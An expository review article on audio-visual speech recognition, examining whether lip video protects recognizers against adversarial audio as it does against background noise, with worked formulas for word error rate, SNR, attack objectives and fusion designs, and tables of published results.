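# Whether lip video protects speech recognition from adversarial audio as it does from noise

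## Speech recognition with lip video, background noise and adversarial audio

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) does this using both the sound and a video of the speaker's mouth. Engineers add the video mainly because of noise, since a camera pointed at one person's lips records only that person, even in a crowded café where the microphone picks up every voice. Human listeners also use both sound and sight. Kim (2025), in *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, cites the McGurk effect, in which people who hear one speech sound while watching lips form another perceive a third. In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) added lip video to a speech recognition system and reduced its word error rate from 25.8% to 5.8%, averaged over several kinds and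 levels of noise.

Adversarial audio is sound that somebody has altered slightly, using a computer search, to make a speech recognizer write the wrong words. Background noise, such as the noise in a café, isn't designed to cause errors, so lip video could help against noise without helping against adversarial audio. Few experiments have directly tested whether it helps against adversarial audio too.

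### From mouth and microphone to text

*Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Lin and Harte, 2024) describes Auto-AVSR, an open-source recognizer from 2023 with a typical design. The recognizer receives sound as a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the air pressure over time. It receives video as a crop around the speaker's mouth, 96 by 96 pixels. The video runs at 25 frames a second in LRS2 (clips from BBC programmes) and LRS3 (clips from TED talks), the two English collections that most of this research uses.

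A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input, converts the waveform into a sequence of feature vectors. A similar network converts the mouth crops, but its first layer spans time as well as height and width, so its output can reflect both movement and shape. The two sequences, still separate, then pass through their own encoders, which are larger networks that adjust the features at each moment using the moments around it.

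Auto-AVSR places the sound and lip features side by side and passes them through a small network that fuses them into one set. After that, a change in the sound alters the same numbers that carry the lip information. The decoder produces the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the fused features and the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that decoders of this type implicitly learn a model of the language during training, which helps them produce plausible wording even when there is little evidence of what was said.

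Other recognizers combine the audio and video streams at different points. Kim distinguishes early fusion, which merges features, from late fusion, which merges the decisions of separate recognizers, and from hybrids, in which the streams interact at several layers. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) examined six recognizers in *Dr. SHAP-AV*. Three feed sound and lip features into a large language model, and one, Whisper-Flamingo, has a decoder that draws on the two streams through separate connections. Here, "fused decoder" means whichever part writes words from both streams.

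Experiments compare three conditions: audio-only, visual-only (automated lip reading from video without sound) and audio-visual. A careful comparison changes as little else as possible. For example, Shi and colleagues kept the same pre-trained network for their audio-only condition and replaced the lip features with zeros.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the recognizer's transcript with the correct one, counts the fewest word changes that turn one into the other, and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

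WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If a speaker says "put the pet in the pen" and the recognizer writes "put the bet in pen today", it has substituted "bet" for "pet", dropped a "the" and inserted "today". Three errors over six words give a WER of 50%. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the transcript of a real 13-word telephone utterance has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%.

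The word error rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert any number of extra words. *The Lipreading Gap* (2026) reports a rate of 198% for the visual-only recognizer VSP-LLM on 2,189 words from a lip-reading test, compared with 83% for human lip readers and 65% for the large version of Auto-AVSR.

Noise needs a measure as well. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of whatever somebody or something added to it, on a logarithmic scale whose unit is the decibel (dB):

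SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / added power)

At 0 dB the speech and the added sound have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the added sound, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. Power grows with the square of amplitude, the height of the wave, so at 30 dB, where the speech has 1,000 times the power, the added sound has about 1/32 of the speech's amplitude.

Tests of noise robustness usually add much louder sounds than that. Shi and colleagues tested at −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 dB. One of their noises was babble, the sound of several people talking at once, which they made for the main comparison by mixing 30 clips of other speech. Babble is hard for a recognizer because it resembles the speech to be transcribed. A single competing voice is even harder, because a recognizer has no sure way to determine from sound alone which speaker to transcribe. A view of the lips can identify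 the right speaker.

### What lips show and what they hide

The lips show only part of speech. Phonemes are the sound units that distinguish one word from another, such as the /p/ and /b/ in "pet" and "bet". A viseme, in the working definition of *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings* (Bear and Harvey, 2018), is "a set of phonemes which have identical appearance on the lips". A speaker closes both lips for /p/, /b/ and /m/, and the differences between them arise out of sight, in the throat and nose.

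The words "pet", "bell" and "men" look nearly the same to a lip reader. Their first consonants are all made with closed lips, their vowel is the same, and their last consonants, /t/, /l/ and /n/, are all made with the tongue behind the teeth and look much alike. Words that sound different but look alike are called homophenes.

Researchers disagree about how many visemes English has. Bear and Harvey combined published groupings of vowels and consonants into 120 candidate maps and found that the choice of map affected recognition. *The Lipreading Gap* uses a map with 22 classes. In any of these maps, several phonemes share a viseme, so several words often match the same lip movements.

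Sentence context and sound both shorten the list. Few sentences would accept "pet", "bell" and "men" equally, and even poor sound can help. *Read My Lips* (2026), which uses the trio pat, bat and mat, notes that weak acoustic cues may distinguish sounds that look the same. Video can also help distinguish sounds that are similar to the ear. The /r/ in "grass" and the /l/ in "glass" can be hard to tell apart by ear, but the face can make the difference plain. This is why audio-visual recognition in noise can do better than either stream alone. Relying on sound to tell homophenes apart is also a weakness, because an attacker who controls the sound controls the cue that would normally separate them.

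### Adversarial audio

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal optimized to cause an error when added to an input. Let x be the recorded sound, v the lip video, y the correct transcript, f the recognizer, and δ the perturbation, which has one value for each sample in the waveform. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the recognizer's output fits a given transcript, and is higher when that transcript is a less likely output.

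In an untargeted attack any wrong transcript will do, so the attacker pushes the output away from the truth:

choose δ to maximize ℓ(f(x + δ, v), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack the attacker has a particular transcript t in mind and pulls the output towards it:

choose δ to minimize ℓ(f(x + δ, v), t), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most the attacker may add. Without a budget, an attacker could ruin a transcript simply by drowning out the speaker. Many papers measure size by the largest single change in the waveform. Others use average power, which converts directly into an SNR. Budgets can be compared only if they are based on the same measure.

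An attack on a system that takes in both sound and video can have a separate budget for each. *Push-Pull* (2022), which concerns the related task of detecting who in a video is speaking, defines its attack this way. Setting the video budget to zero gives an attack on the sound alone, which is the case of interest here. The lip video v still appears in the formulas. The attacker cannot change it but may well know it, and can then search for an audio perturbation that works despite that particular video.

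The success of the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how to change each point in the waveform to raise or lower the loss fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the output. White-box access is a realistic assumption for a recognizer like Auto-AVSR, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but a strong one for a company's private system.

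*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that some early attacks produced wrong transcripts without controlling the wording, while others got older kinds of recognizer to output chosen commands by synthesizing entirely new audio. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then showed that a small change to an existing recording could produce any transcript the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner had white-box access to DeepSpeech, an audio-only neural recognizer. They picked ten incorrect phrases at random for each of 100 recordings and counted a success only if the output matched the phrase exactly. Every attempt succeeded. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, or output nothing while a person spoke.

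The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. This figure compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, so it is not an SNR, which compares average powers. The two can differ by many decibels because speech alternates between high peaks and near silence. Qin and colleagues report that listeners could hear the perturbations, and that the attack failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Their own attack made the perturbation nearly inaudible by placing it where louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask it, and it still worked with simulated room echoes.

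A falling attack success rate is weaker evidence of protection than a falling WER. In a targeted attack, lip video might spoil one word of the attacker's phrase. The attack would then count as a failure under the exact-match rule, even though the transcript could still have almost nothing to do with what the speaker said. For an untargeted attack, WER measures how much harm was done, which may be no more than a misspelling. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks usually uninteresting for that reason.

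### Why one might expect protection

The case for expecting lip video to protect against adversarial audio rests on four premises.

1. Lip video carries speech information that no change to the sound can touch.
2. The recognizer turns to that information when the sound is unreliable.
3. Adversarial audio acts on the recognizer as noise does.
4. The lip information is enough to correct the resulting errors.

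The first is close to true by definition, provided the attacker doesn't alter the video. Cappellazzo and colleagues call lip movements "inherently immune to acoustic corruption". *AV2AV* (2023) tested a system that translates speech from sound and lip video. As the level of babble rose, the translation score from sound alone fell steeply, while the score from lip video alone was the same at every level because its input never changed. But this immunity covers only the video input, and once a system fuses video with sound, the features that the decoder reads depend on the sound as well.

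Cappellazzo and colleagues found that most of their six recognizers relied more on the video as babble grew louder. However, recognizers have to learn to do this in training. Shi and colleagues warn that a recognizer trained on clean recordings may rely too heavily on the sound, because speech is easier to recognize from sound than from lips, and then fail to use the lips when there is noise. The usual remedy is to train on noisy recordings, which teaches the recognizer what noise is like but may help little against a perturbation that does not resemble noise.

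So the protection lip video offers depends a good deal on how closely adversarial audio resembles noise. There is reason to doubt the resemblance, because an attacker selects a harmful signal from all those within the budget, while noise is not chosen for its effect. Lip video also can't correct every error, since some words, called homophenes, look the same on the lips. If the audio is altered to sound like "bell" when the speaker said "pet", the video won't reveal the mistake.

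*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) notes that combining audio and video strengthens models on clean data, but that nobody knew whether this robustness would hold under attack. Its experiments test event recognition in video, with perturbations to both audio and video, so they apply to speech transcription only by analogy.

### Three strengths of protection

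"Lip video helps" can mean several things, and the premises do not support all of them equally. Carry-over is the extent to which the advantage of audio-visual over audio-only recognition in noise also appears under adversarial audio. It comes in three strengths:

1. Lower error: at the same perturbation budget, the audio-visual recognizer has a lower WER than the audio-only one.
2. A decibel gain: the attacker needs a larger perturbation to do the same damage to the audio-visual recognizer, and the difference in decibels measures the protection.
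3. Restoration: the WER under attack returns close to its level without an attack.

The decibel gain is adapted from research on noise. Lin and Harte measure the WER of an audio-only recognizer at 0 dB SNR, find the SNR at which its audio-visual counterpart has the same WER, and call the difference between the two SNRs the effective SNR gain. They recommend reporting it beside the WER, because the system with the lowest error rate in their comparison was not the one that gained most from lip video. The same calculation works for adversarial perturbations, provided that the attacker optimizes separately against each recognizer. A perturbation computed for the audio-only model and replayed to the audio-visual one may fail merely because the models differ, and the gain would then be wrongly attributed to lip video.

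Some invented numbers show how far apart the three can lie. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation.

| SNR of the perturbation | Audio-only WER | Visual-only WER | Audio-visual WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 30% | 2% |
| 40 dB | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| 36 dB | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 30 dB | 95% | 30% | 90% |

The audio-visual recognizer has the lower error at every level, although the difference shrinks to five points at 30 dB. Lip video also provides a gain of 4 dB, since the attacker needs a perturbation at 36 dB instead of 40 dB to reach a WER of 60%. This raises the perturbation's amplitude from 1/100 to about 1/63 of the speech amplitude, which is still very quiet. Lip video does not come close to restoring the accuracy the recognizer had without an attack. Even the weakest attack in the table raises the audio-visual WER from 2% to 35%, and a transcript with a third of its words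 wrong is unusable.

In all three attacked rows, this imaginary recognizer would have done better with lip video alone. The visual-only WER is 30%, and the audio-visual WER is higher because the fused decoder still uses the corrupted sound. A researcher who published only the audio-only and audio-visual columns could correctly report that lip video reduces the damage, but would miss that adding the audio to the video increased the error.

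## How much lip video helps in background noise

People follow speech in noise better when they can see the speaker. Sumby and Pollack (1954), in *Visual Contribution to Speech Intelligibility in Noise*, tested listeners with and without a view of the speaker's face, varying the noise level and vocabulary size. According to Nielsen's (2004) summary of the experiment, even listeners with no lip-reading training always did better when they saw the face.

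Sumby and Pollack also measured the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible, and found that fraction roughly the same at every noise level. A listener who catches 90% of the words by ear can gain at most 10 percentage points from seeing the face, while one who catches 20% can gain up to 80. If the fraction were a half, seeing the face would raise the first listener's score from 90% to 95% and the second's from 20% to 60%. Seeing the face therefore adds many more words in loud noise, mainly because there are more words left to recover.

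The same comparison works for recognizers:

share of errors removed = (audio-only WER − audio-visual WER) / audio-only WER

For recognizers, this share mostly shrinks as the sound gets cleaner, whereas for Sumby and Pollack's listeners it stayed about the same from loud noise to clean speech. Lip video therefore helps recognizers even less on clean speech than the human result would suggest.

### From loud babble to clean speech

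Shi and colleagues first pre-trained AV-HuBERT, the recognizer they tested in 2022, on 1,326 hours of untranscribed English video from the VoxCeleb2 collection. They hid stretches of the input and trained the network to predict which of a set of automatically discovered speech categories each hidden moment belonged to. This teaches the network which lip movements go with which sounds. They then fine-tuned it on 433 hours of transcribed TED talks from LRS3.

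In both stages, they added noise to some of the clips: music, natural sounds, babble or one other person talking. The training noise was always at 0 dB. The voices in the test noise came from people who were not in the training noise.

Averaged over four kinds of noise at five SNRs, video reduced the WER from 25.8% to 5.8%, but the size of the reduction varied greatly between conditions. With one competing speaker at −10 dB, video reduced the WER from 81.7% to 11.4%. With music and natural sounds at the same SNR, video reduced it from 38.7% to 9.7%. On clean recordings, the WER was 1.6% without video and 1.4% with it.

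Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Whisper-Flamingo*, started instead from Whisper, an audio-only recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of speech. They fine-tuned it on noisy TED talks, froze it, and inserted new layers into its decoder that read lip features from AV-HuBERT. Leaving out a normalization step, each new layer begins with

x′ = x + tanh(α) × Attn(x, v)

where x is the decoder's current set of features, v is the lip features, and Attn is an operation that draws on the relevant moments of the video. The number α works as a gate. It starts at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so at first the decoder behaves exactly like the audio-only model. Training then changes α, and the video begins to affect the transcript. Since the rest of Whisper stays frozen, the comparison with the audio-only model is unusually clean.

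The table gives WERs in babble made from 30 LRS3 speakers. The two research groups made their babble the same way but not from identical files.

| SNR of the babble | AV-HuBERT, LRS3: audio-only | AV-HuBERT, LRS3: audio-visual | Whisper, LRS3: audio-only | Whisper-Flamingo, LRS3: audio-visual | Whisper, LRS2: audio-only | Whisper-Flamingo, LRS2: audio-visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 97.5% | 34.9% | 111% | 42.6% | 136% | 102% |
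| −5 dB | 62.3% | 16.6% | 71.1% | 28.0% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| 0 dB | 15.7% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 15.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 dB | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 dB | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Clean | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

(The babble figures for AV-HuBERT are those of Shi and colleagues. With them, the overall audio-visual average comes to 6.3% rather than the 5.8% they report. Rouditchenko and colleagues list slightly lower babble figures for the same system, which do average out at 5.8%.)

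On LRS3, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, video removes 63% of AV-HuBERT's errors and 49% of Whisper's. At 10 dB, it removes only 23% of AV-HuBERT's errors and none of Whisper's.

The LRS2 columns show a much smaller gain from the same method. At 0 dB, video removes only 17% of the errors on these BBC clips. Rouditchenko and colleagues suggest that this may be because the lip-reading network had learned from TED talks and VoxCeleb2, and they did not update it for LRS2. Lip movements in BBC programmes presumably carry about as much information as those in TED talks, but the network may not have learned to use it.

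The amount of training video seems to matter across languages too. *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine languages. In babble at 0 dB, video reduced the medium-sized model's WER from 12.3% to 7.4% in English (433 hours of training video), from 36.1% to 28.0% in Spanish (178 hours) and from 96.4% to 95.3% in Arabic (16 hours). The Spanish gain showed the usual decline as the babble became quieter, from about 27 points at −5 dB to 8 at 0 dB and 1 at 5 dB. On clean speech, the average WER for the eight languages other than English was 20.1% without video and 20.4% with it.

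### How the gain depends on training

Adding video does not always make a recognizer more accurate, even in loud noise. Before settling on gated layers, Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues tried encoding the audio and video separately and combining them with a small network. In babble at 0 dB, this version had a WER of 16.5%, compared with 12.6% for Whisper on audio alone and 7.0% for the version with gated layers. Auto-AVSR combines its streams in much the same way as the small-network version and works well, so the problem may be less the design than adding it to a recognizer already trained on audio.

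In the multilingual work, the gain from video depended on training the model partly without sound. Rouditchenko and colleagues removed the sound features from half of the training examples, so the decoder had to transcribe those from the lips. Their small model then reached an average WER of 36.6% across Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese in babble at 0 dB. Without this training, the model had not learned to use the video, and its WER was 44.6%, slightly worse than the audio-only model's 44.4%.

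Shi and colleagues measured how much the benefit of video depends on including noise in training. They used a smaller version of AV-HuBERT with 30 hours of transcribed speech. When they trained it on clean sound throughout, video reduced the average WER in noise from 46.3% to 28.2%, removing 39% of the errors. When they added noise in both stages of training, video reduced the WER from 33.3% to 10.3%, removing 69%. The benefit of noisy pre-training over no pre-training was greatest around 0 dB, the level they had used in training.

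Lip video helps somewhat even when a recognizer has never been trained on noise, but much of the large published gain comes from training on the same general kind of noise used in the test. These training recipes include nothing resembling an adversarial perturbation, so only the smaller gain seen without noise training might reasonably be expected to carry over to adversarial audio without further work.

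### What a recognizer can read from lips alone

The first premise is that lip video carries speech information that no change to the sound can affect. Visual-only WER measures how well a recognizer can extract that information, and so how well it could work if the sound were useless. In *AVSRBench*, Jain and Harte (2026) tested Auto-AVSR, AV-HuBERT and Llama-AVSR (which uses a large language model as its decoder) on six speech datasets.

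The collections include LRS2, LRS3 and GRID, which consists of six-word commands such as "place blue in b 7 please". The speakers in LombardGrid read sentences of the same form while loud noise played in their headphones, which makes people speak up and exaggerate their mouth movements. The recorded sound is clean, and the collection includes front and side views. TCD-TIMIT contains read sentences, and RoomReader contains tutorials held over Zoom. Each cell below gives the visual-only, audio-only and audio-visual WER, in that order.

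| Speech | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3 | 19.10 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 28.69 / 1.95 / 1.47 | 26.20 / 0.74 / 0.79 |
| LRS2 | 14.65 / 1.46 / 1.76 | 38.00 / 8.26 / 7.25 | 41.57 / 5.07 / 4.58 |
| GRID | 66.53 / 12.57 / 21.47 | 83.80 / 42.42 / 42.98 | 116.39 / 42.26 / 84.14 |
| LombardGrid | 78.69 / 14.02 / 11.73 | 94.80 / 34.04 / 33.64 | 145.11 / 36.41 / 39.20 |
| TCD-TIMIT, untrained speakers facing the camera | 45.57 / 6.59 / 10.88 | 63.73 / 16.83 / 18.24 | 87.95 / 8.47 / 15.25 |
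| RoomReader | 110.07 / 25.40 / 26.39 | 92.54 / 36.18 / 34.44 | 311.48 / 88.01 / 128.54 |

On TED talks, Auto-AVSR gets roughly four words in five right from the lips alone, but its WER is still 19 times as high as with clean sound. On Zoom conversations, none of the three produces usable text from video. Jain and Harte point to informal wording, people looking away from the camera, and very short turns such as "yeah", which give a lip reader little information. For these short inputs, Llama-AVSR may write long stretches of unrelated text, which is how its WER gets above 300%.

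Auto-AVSR reads lips much more accurately when speakers articulate clearly. Its visual-only WER on TCD-TIMIT was 25.91% for professional lipspeakers, who train to speak clearly for people with hearing loss, and 45.57% for untrained speakers. Increasing the training data from 1,759 to 3,448 hours reduced its visual-only WER from 31.14% to 19.10% on LRS3, but only from 113.20% to 110.07% on RoomReader.

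People also differ in how well they read lips. In *Development and Evaluation of Video Recordings for the OLSA Matrix Sentence Test* (2019), participants watched silent speech and chose the words from a fixed set, which is much easier than open transcription. They got 50% of the words right on average, with individual scores from 0 to 84%. Better lip readers also gained more from video when it was added to noisy audio.

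The first premise therefore holds, but the protection lip video could offer varies greatly by setting. For a speaker facing the camera in conditions like those in the training videos, a recognizer that completely ignored adversarial audio could still recognize most of the words. On a video call, it would recognize almost none, even if the video were unaltered.

Visual-only WERs also help explain how video helps in noise. In babble at −10 dB, AV-HuBERT's audio-visual WER was 34.9%. Jain and Harte give its visual-only WER on the same collection as 28.69% in one table and 34.04% in another, so at that noise level the recognizer did no better than it could from the lips alone. With a single competing speaker at −10 dB, its audio-visual WER was 11.4%, far better than lip reading. The sound still contained most of what the recognizer needed, and the lips showed which voice to follow. An adversarial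 perturbation usually leaves only one audible speaker, so the recognizer doesn't need the lips to choose between voices. That may matter, because Shi and colleagues found their largest gains with a competing speaker.

### Where video adds nothing or does harm

Video makes almost no difference on clean TED talks. Adding it changes Auto-AVSR's WER from 1.00% to 0.90% and Llama-AVSR's from 0.74% to 0.79%. *Beyond the Mouth* (2026) also reports a small effect with clean audio in a sentence recognition test, where features from the mouth and lower face raised accuracy by 0.5 points. At 0 dB, the same features raised accuracy by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 13.0).

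Adding video can make recognition worse on less familiar material. It raised Auto-AVSR's WER on GRID from 12.57% to 21.47% and doubled Llama-AVSR's. On TCD-TIMIT it made all three recognizers worse, even for the professional lipspeakers. Many of the audio-only errors on GRID are only spelling differences, such as "be" for the letter B, so these WERs need careful interpretation. The visual-only errors are of a different kind. For example, AV-HuBERT turned "place blue in b 7 please" into "but it's blue and pizzaval bees".

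Jain and Harte conclude that current recognizers use visual features regardless of their quality, which adds errors to a good audio stream. That fits their GRID results well but their side-view results less well. When the camera in LombardGrid moved from the front to the side, Auto-AVSR's visual-only WER rose from 64.88% to 92.50%, but its audio-visual WER barely changed, from 11.59% to 11.87%. Both audio-visual results are better than the 14.03% it got from audio alone. So the same recognizer gained a little from video that was nearly useless by itself, but lost a lot on GRID from video that was easier to read. The effect of the video therefore doesn't depend only on how well the recognizer can read the lips.

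A recognizer that combines audio and video can also do worse than one that uses video alone. In *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*, Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026) trained three Spanish recognizers on the same material, one using audio and video, one using only audio and one using only video. Part of the video was synthetic, made by a program that animated the mouths in still photographs to match real recordings. With no added noise, the audio-visual recognizer was slightly better than the audio-only one on all three test collections, with word error rates of 8.1% and 8.6% respectively on the easiest.

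In babble from 0 to −20 dB, the audio-visual recognizer's word error rate was about 5% to 10% lower, in relative terms, than the audio-only recognizer's. Below about −3 dB, however, the video-only recognizer slightly beat the audio-visual one. With technical and environmental noise, which resembles speech less, this didn't happen until about −18 dB. Buitrago and colleagues attribute the result to the sound having little useful information left in it. But if the sound were merely useless, a good fused recognizer should do as well as the video-only one.

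The fused recognizer may have fallen short because the babble pulled its transcript towards wrong words, or the video-only recognizer may have become a better lip reader because it never had sound to rely on. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the three models were trained separately. Even without noise, the video-only WERs ranged from 67.1% to 98%, so the crossover happened among transcripts too inaccurate to use. The result is still a real example of the pattern in the invented table earlier, where a recognizer would have done better to ignore the sound.

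### Counting the gain in decibels

WER reductions are hard to compare between a good recognizer and a poor one. Effective SNR gain avoids this problem by measuring how many extra decibels of noise the video makes up for. The measure goes back to *Large-vocabulary audio-visual speech recognition by machines and humans* (Potamianos, Neti and colleagues, 2001), which compared machines and humans in babble. Both gained about 6 dB from video, with the audio-only result at 10 dB as the reference. Lin and Harte moved the reference to 0 dB because modern recognizers make so few errors at 10 dB.

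In Lin and Harte's tests with pink noise (a steady hiss weighted towards low frequencies), the gain from lip video was only loosely related to accuracy. Auto-AVSR had the lowest WERs and gained 3.7 dB on LRS2 and 2.5 dB on LRS3. AVEC, a recognizer from the same year, had the highest WERs in noise but gained the most, 6.1 dB and 4.4 dB. AV-RelScore gained 4.0 dB and 2.3 dB. When Lin and Harte used the old reference of 10 dB, none of the three recognizers reached the 6 dB gain reported in 2001.

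Even the largest of these gains would be a modest defence. If a gain of 6.1 dB carried over exactly to adversarial audio, an attacker could cancel it by roughly doubling the amplitude of the perturbation.

Linear interpolation between the points in the babble table also gives a rough gain for those recognizers. At the 0 dB reference, the gain is about 4.6 dB for AV-HuBERT, and for Whisper-Flamingo it is about 1.4 dB on LRS3 and 0.2 dB on LRS2. With a single competing speaker, AV-HuBERT gains more than 10 dB, because its audio-visual WER at −10 dB is well below its audio-only WER at 0 dB.

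A trivial benefit can look large in decibels, depending on the reference noise level. AV-HuBERT has a WER of 2.6% from sound alone at 10 dB and the same WER with video at 5 dB. This 5 dB gain is larger than the gain at the 0 dB reference, but at 10 dB video prevents only six errors per thousand words. A decibel figure should therefore appear with both WER curves.

Lin and Harte also checked whether the recognizers were using the lips by digitally painting out the mouth for a third of each word, at 0 dB on LRS2. Hiding the start of each word raised Auto-AVSR's WER from 3.5% to 6.1%, and hiding the middle raised it to 5.9%. AVEC's WER rose from 15.6% to 24.6% with the start hidden and 27.0% with the middle hidden. People get most of their help from the lips early in a word, since the mouth often moves into position before the sound begins. None of the recognizers clearly depended more on the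 start than on the middle.

Schweitzer, Montagnini and colleagues (*Multimodal Integration in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, 2024) used methods from experimental psychology to compare AV-HuBERT with people. They judged the model's integration of sound and sight "mediocre" compared with human performance, but called their results preliminary. If they are right, current recognizers leave some of the information in lip movements unused, and video could help more than has been measured so far.

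### From noisy speech to nearly clean attacks

Nearly all the noise in these experiments was at 10 dB SNR or below. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations peaked on average 31 dB below the recording. Even allowing for the difference between peaks and average power, they are close to the clean end of the tables, where video removes few errors and sometimes causes new ones.

Video helps little when the audio is clean, partly because an audio-only recognizer already gets 98 or 99 words in a hundred right. A successful adversarial attack makes the recognizer produce a badly wrong transcript while barely lowering the SNR. In Sumby and Pollack's terms, the possible contribution of the lips then becomes large again.

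Experiments with ordinary noise reveal little about quiet noise that causes many errors, because errors usually increase with loudness. The type of noise also matters. In *Read My Lips*, changing the babble from a cafeteria recording to a restaurant or a mixture of six talkers, all at −5 dB SNR, raised Whisper's WER from 52.9% to above 90%. With adversarial audio, loudness and errors are almost unrelated. A recognizer that uses lip video only when the sound is noisy would therefore get almost no help from it against a perturbation at 30 or 40 dB SNR, however wrong its transcript was.

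## How recognizers weigh sound against lip video

The second premise is that a recognizer relies more on lip video when the sound is unreliable. A typical recognizer is given no measure of how noisy its input is, so any shift towards the video has to come from how the network combines the two streams and what it learned in training.

### Three ways to combine the streams

Auto-AVSR has the simplest design. The small network that fuses its sound and lip features has two layers, whose sizes *Auto-AVSR* (2023) gives as 8,192 and 768 numbers. Leaving out a constant, the first layer computes

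h = σ(W₁a + W₂v)

where a is the sound features, v is the lip features, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and after that they are the same in a quiet room and a loud bar. The balance can still move a little, because noisy sound may produce weaker or less distinctive features. But the recognizer has no way to reduce W₁ when the sound is bad.

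Recognizers built on large language models, such as Llama-AVSR, use attention instead. They turn each stream into 12.5 features a second and put both into one sequence. At each step, attention scores every feature for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. The scores depend on the features, so the weights can change with the input. Suppose one sound feature scores 2 and one lip feature scores 0. Softmax, the usual conversion, gives the sound a weight of e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%, and the lips 12%. If noise lowers the sound's score to 0, each gets 50%.

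AV-HuBERT also uses attention, but it first merges the sound and lip features of each moment. Its attention layers (24 in the large version) then weigh moments against each other rather than sound against lips. They can still use information from nearby moments with clearer sound, and can learn to extract different information from the merged features depending on what those features contain.

Whisper-Flamingo keeps the audio and video streams separate until the decoder. Each decoder block first adds information from the video through a gated layer, then attends to the text so far, and then to the sound. Like Auto-AVSR's weights, the gates that Rouditchenko and colleagues added don't change in response to noise after training. The attention inside the gated layer spreads its weights over moments of the video, so it determines which lip movements count but not how much the video counts relative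 to the sound. The balance can still shift indirectly, because the same contribution from the video has more effect when poor sound leaves the decoder with no clearly favored word.

Some designers add an explicit estimate of reliability. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AD-AVSR*, use the lips to help calculate a mask m, with values between 0 (unreliable) and 1 (reliable), for the sound features f. The recognizer then uses

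f × m + f = f × (1 + m)

The formula adds the original sound back, so a completely unreliable feature passes through unchanged, while a reliable one is doubled. The mask can therefore halve the weight of bad sound relative to good sound, but can't remove it. AV-RelScore also scores the reliability of each stream, but in Lin and Harte's tests it gained fewer decibels from lip video than AVEC, which doesn't score reliability.

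### What training on noise teaches

Training adjusts the network only to make the correct transcript more likely. If the sound in noisy examples leads to errors that the lip video could have prevented, the network will learn to use the video more when the input has the features that distinguish those examples. Which sounds the network treats as unreliable therefore depends on the noises in the training data.

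The noise used in training differs between recognizers. Auto-AVSR was trained on clean speech and on speech with babble noise at six signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 20 dB. These seven conditions were equally common, so fewer than a third of the examples were at 0 dB or below. Whisper-Flamingo and AV-HuBERT were both trained with the same four kinds of noise at 0 dB.

A single competing speaker can make a recognizer do worse with sound and video together than with video alone. *Read My Lips* reports tests in which another person talks 5 dB louder than the person on screen. Auto-AVSR had a WER of 93.6% with sound and video, but 49.4% from the lips alone. Llama-AVSR had 90.4% and 58.8%. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, AV-HuBERT, which was trained with competing speakers, had a WER of 11.4% against an even louder competitor. The clips were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable,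 but the gap is so large that training is a likely cause. A competing speaker is also closer to adversarial audio than babble is, because a louder second voice is clear speech with the wrong words.

Training on noise can also make a recognizer rely more on the lips when the sound is clean. In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, Grasse and Tata (2024) paired recordings of one word with video of another, such as the sound of "mail" with lips saying "deal", which people may hear as "nail". They compared versions of AV-HuBERT and two other networks trained with and without noise, checking which of the three words each network's internal features most resembled. In every case, training on noise made the features resemble the lip word or the in-between word more often.

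Grasse and Tata also trained versions of their own small network with different levels of babble. The lips had more influence as the training SNR fell from 10 to −5 dB, but the networks trained at −10 and −15 dB always matched the sound, and Grasse and Tata don't know why. Their results show that training with noise makes the lips more influential. They don't show that the lips would correct a wrong word, because the comparison used internal features, not transcripts.

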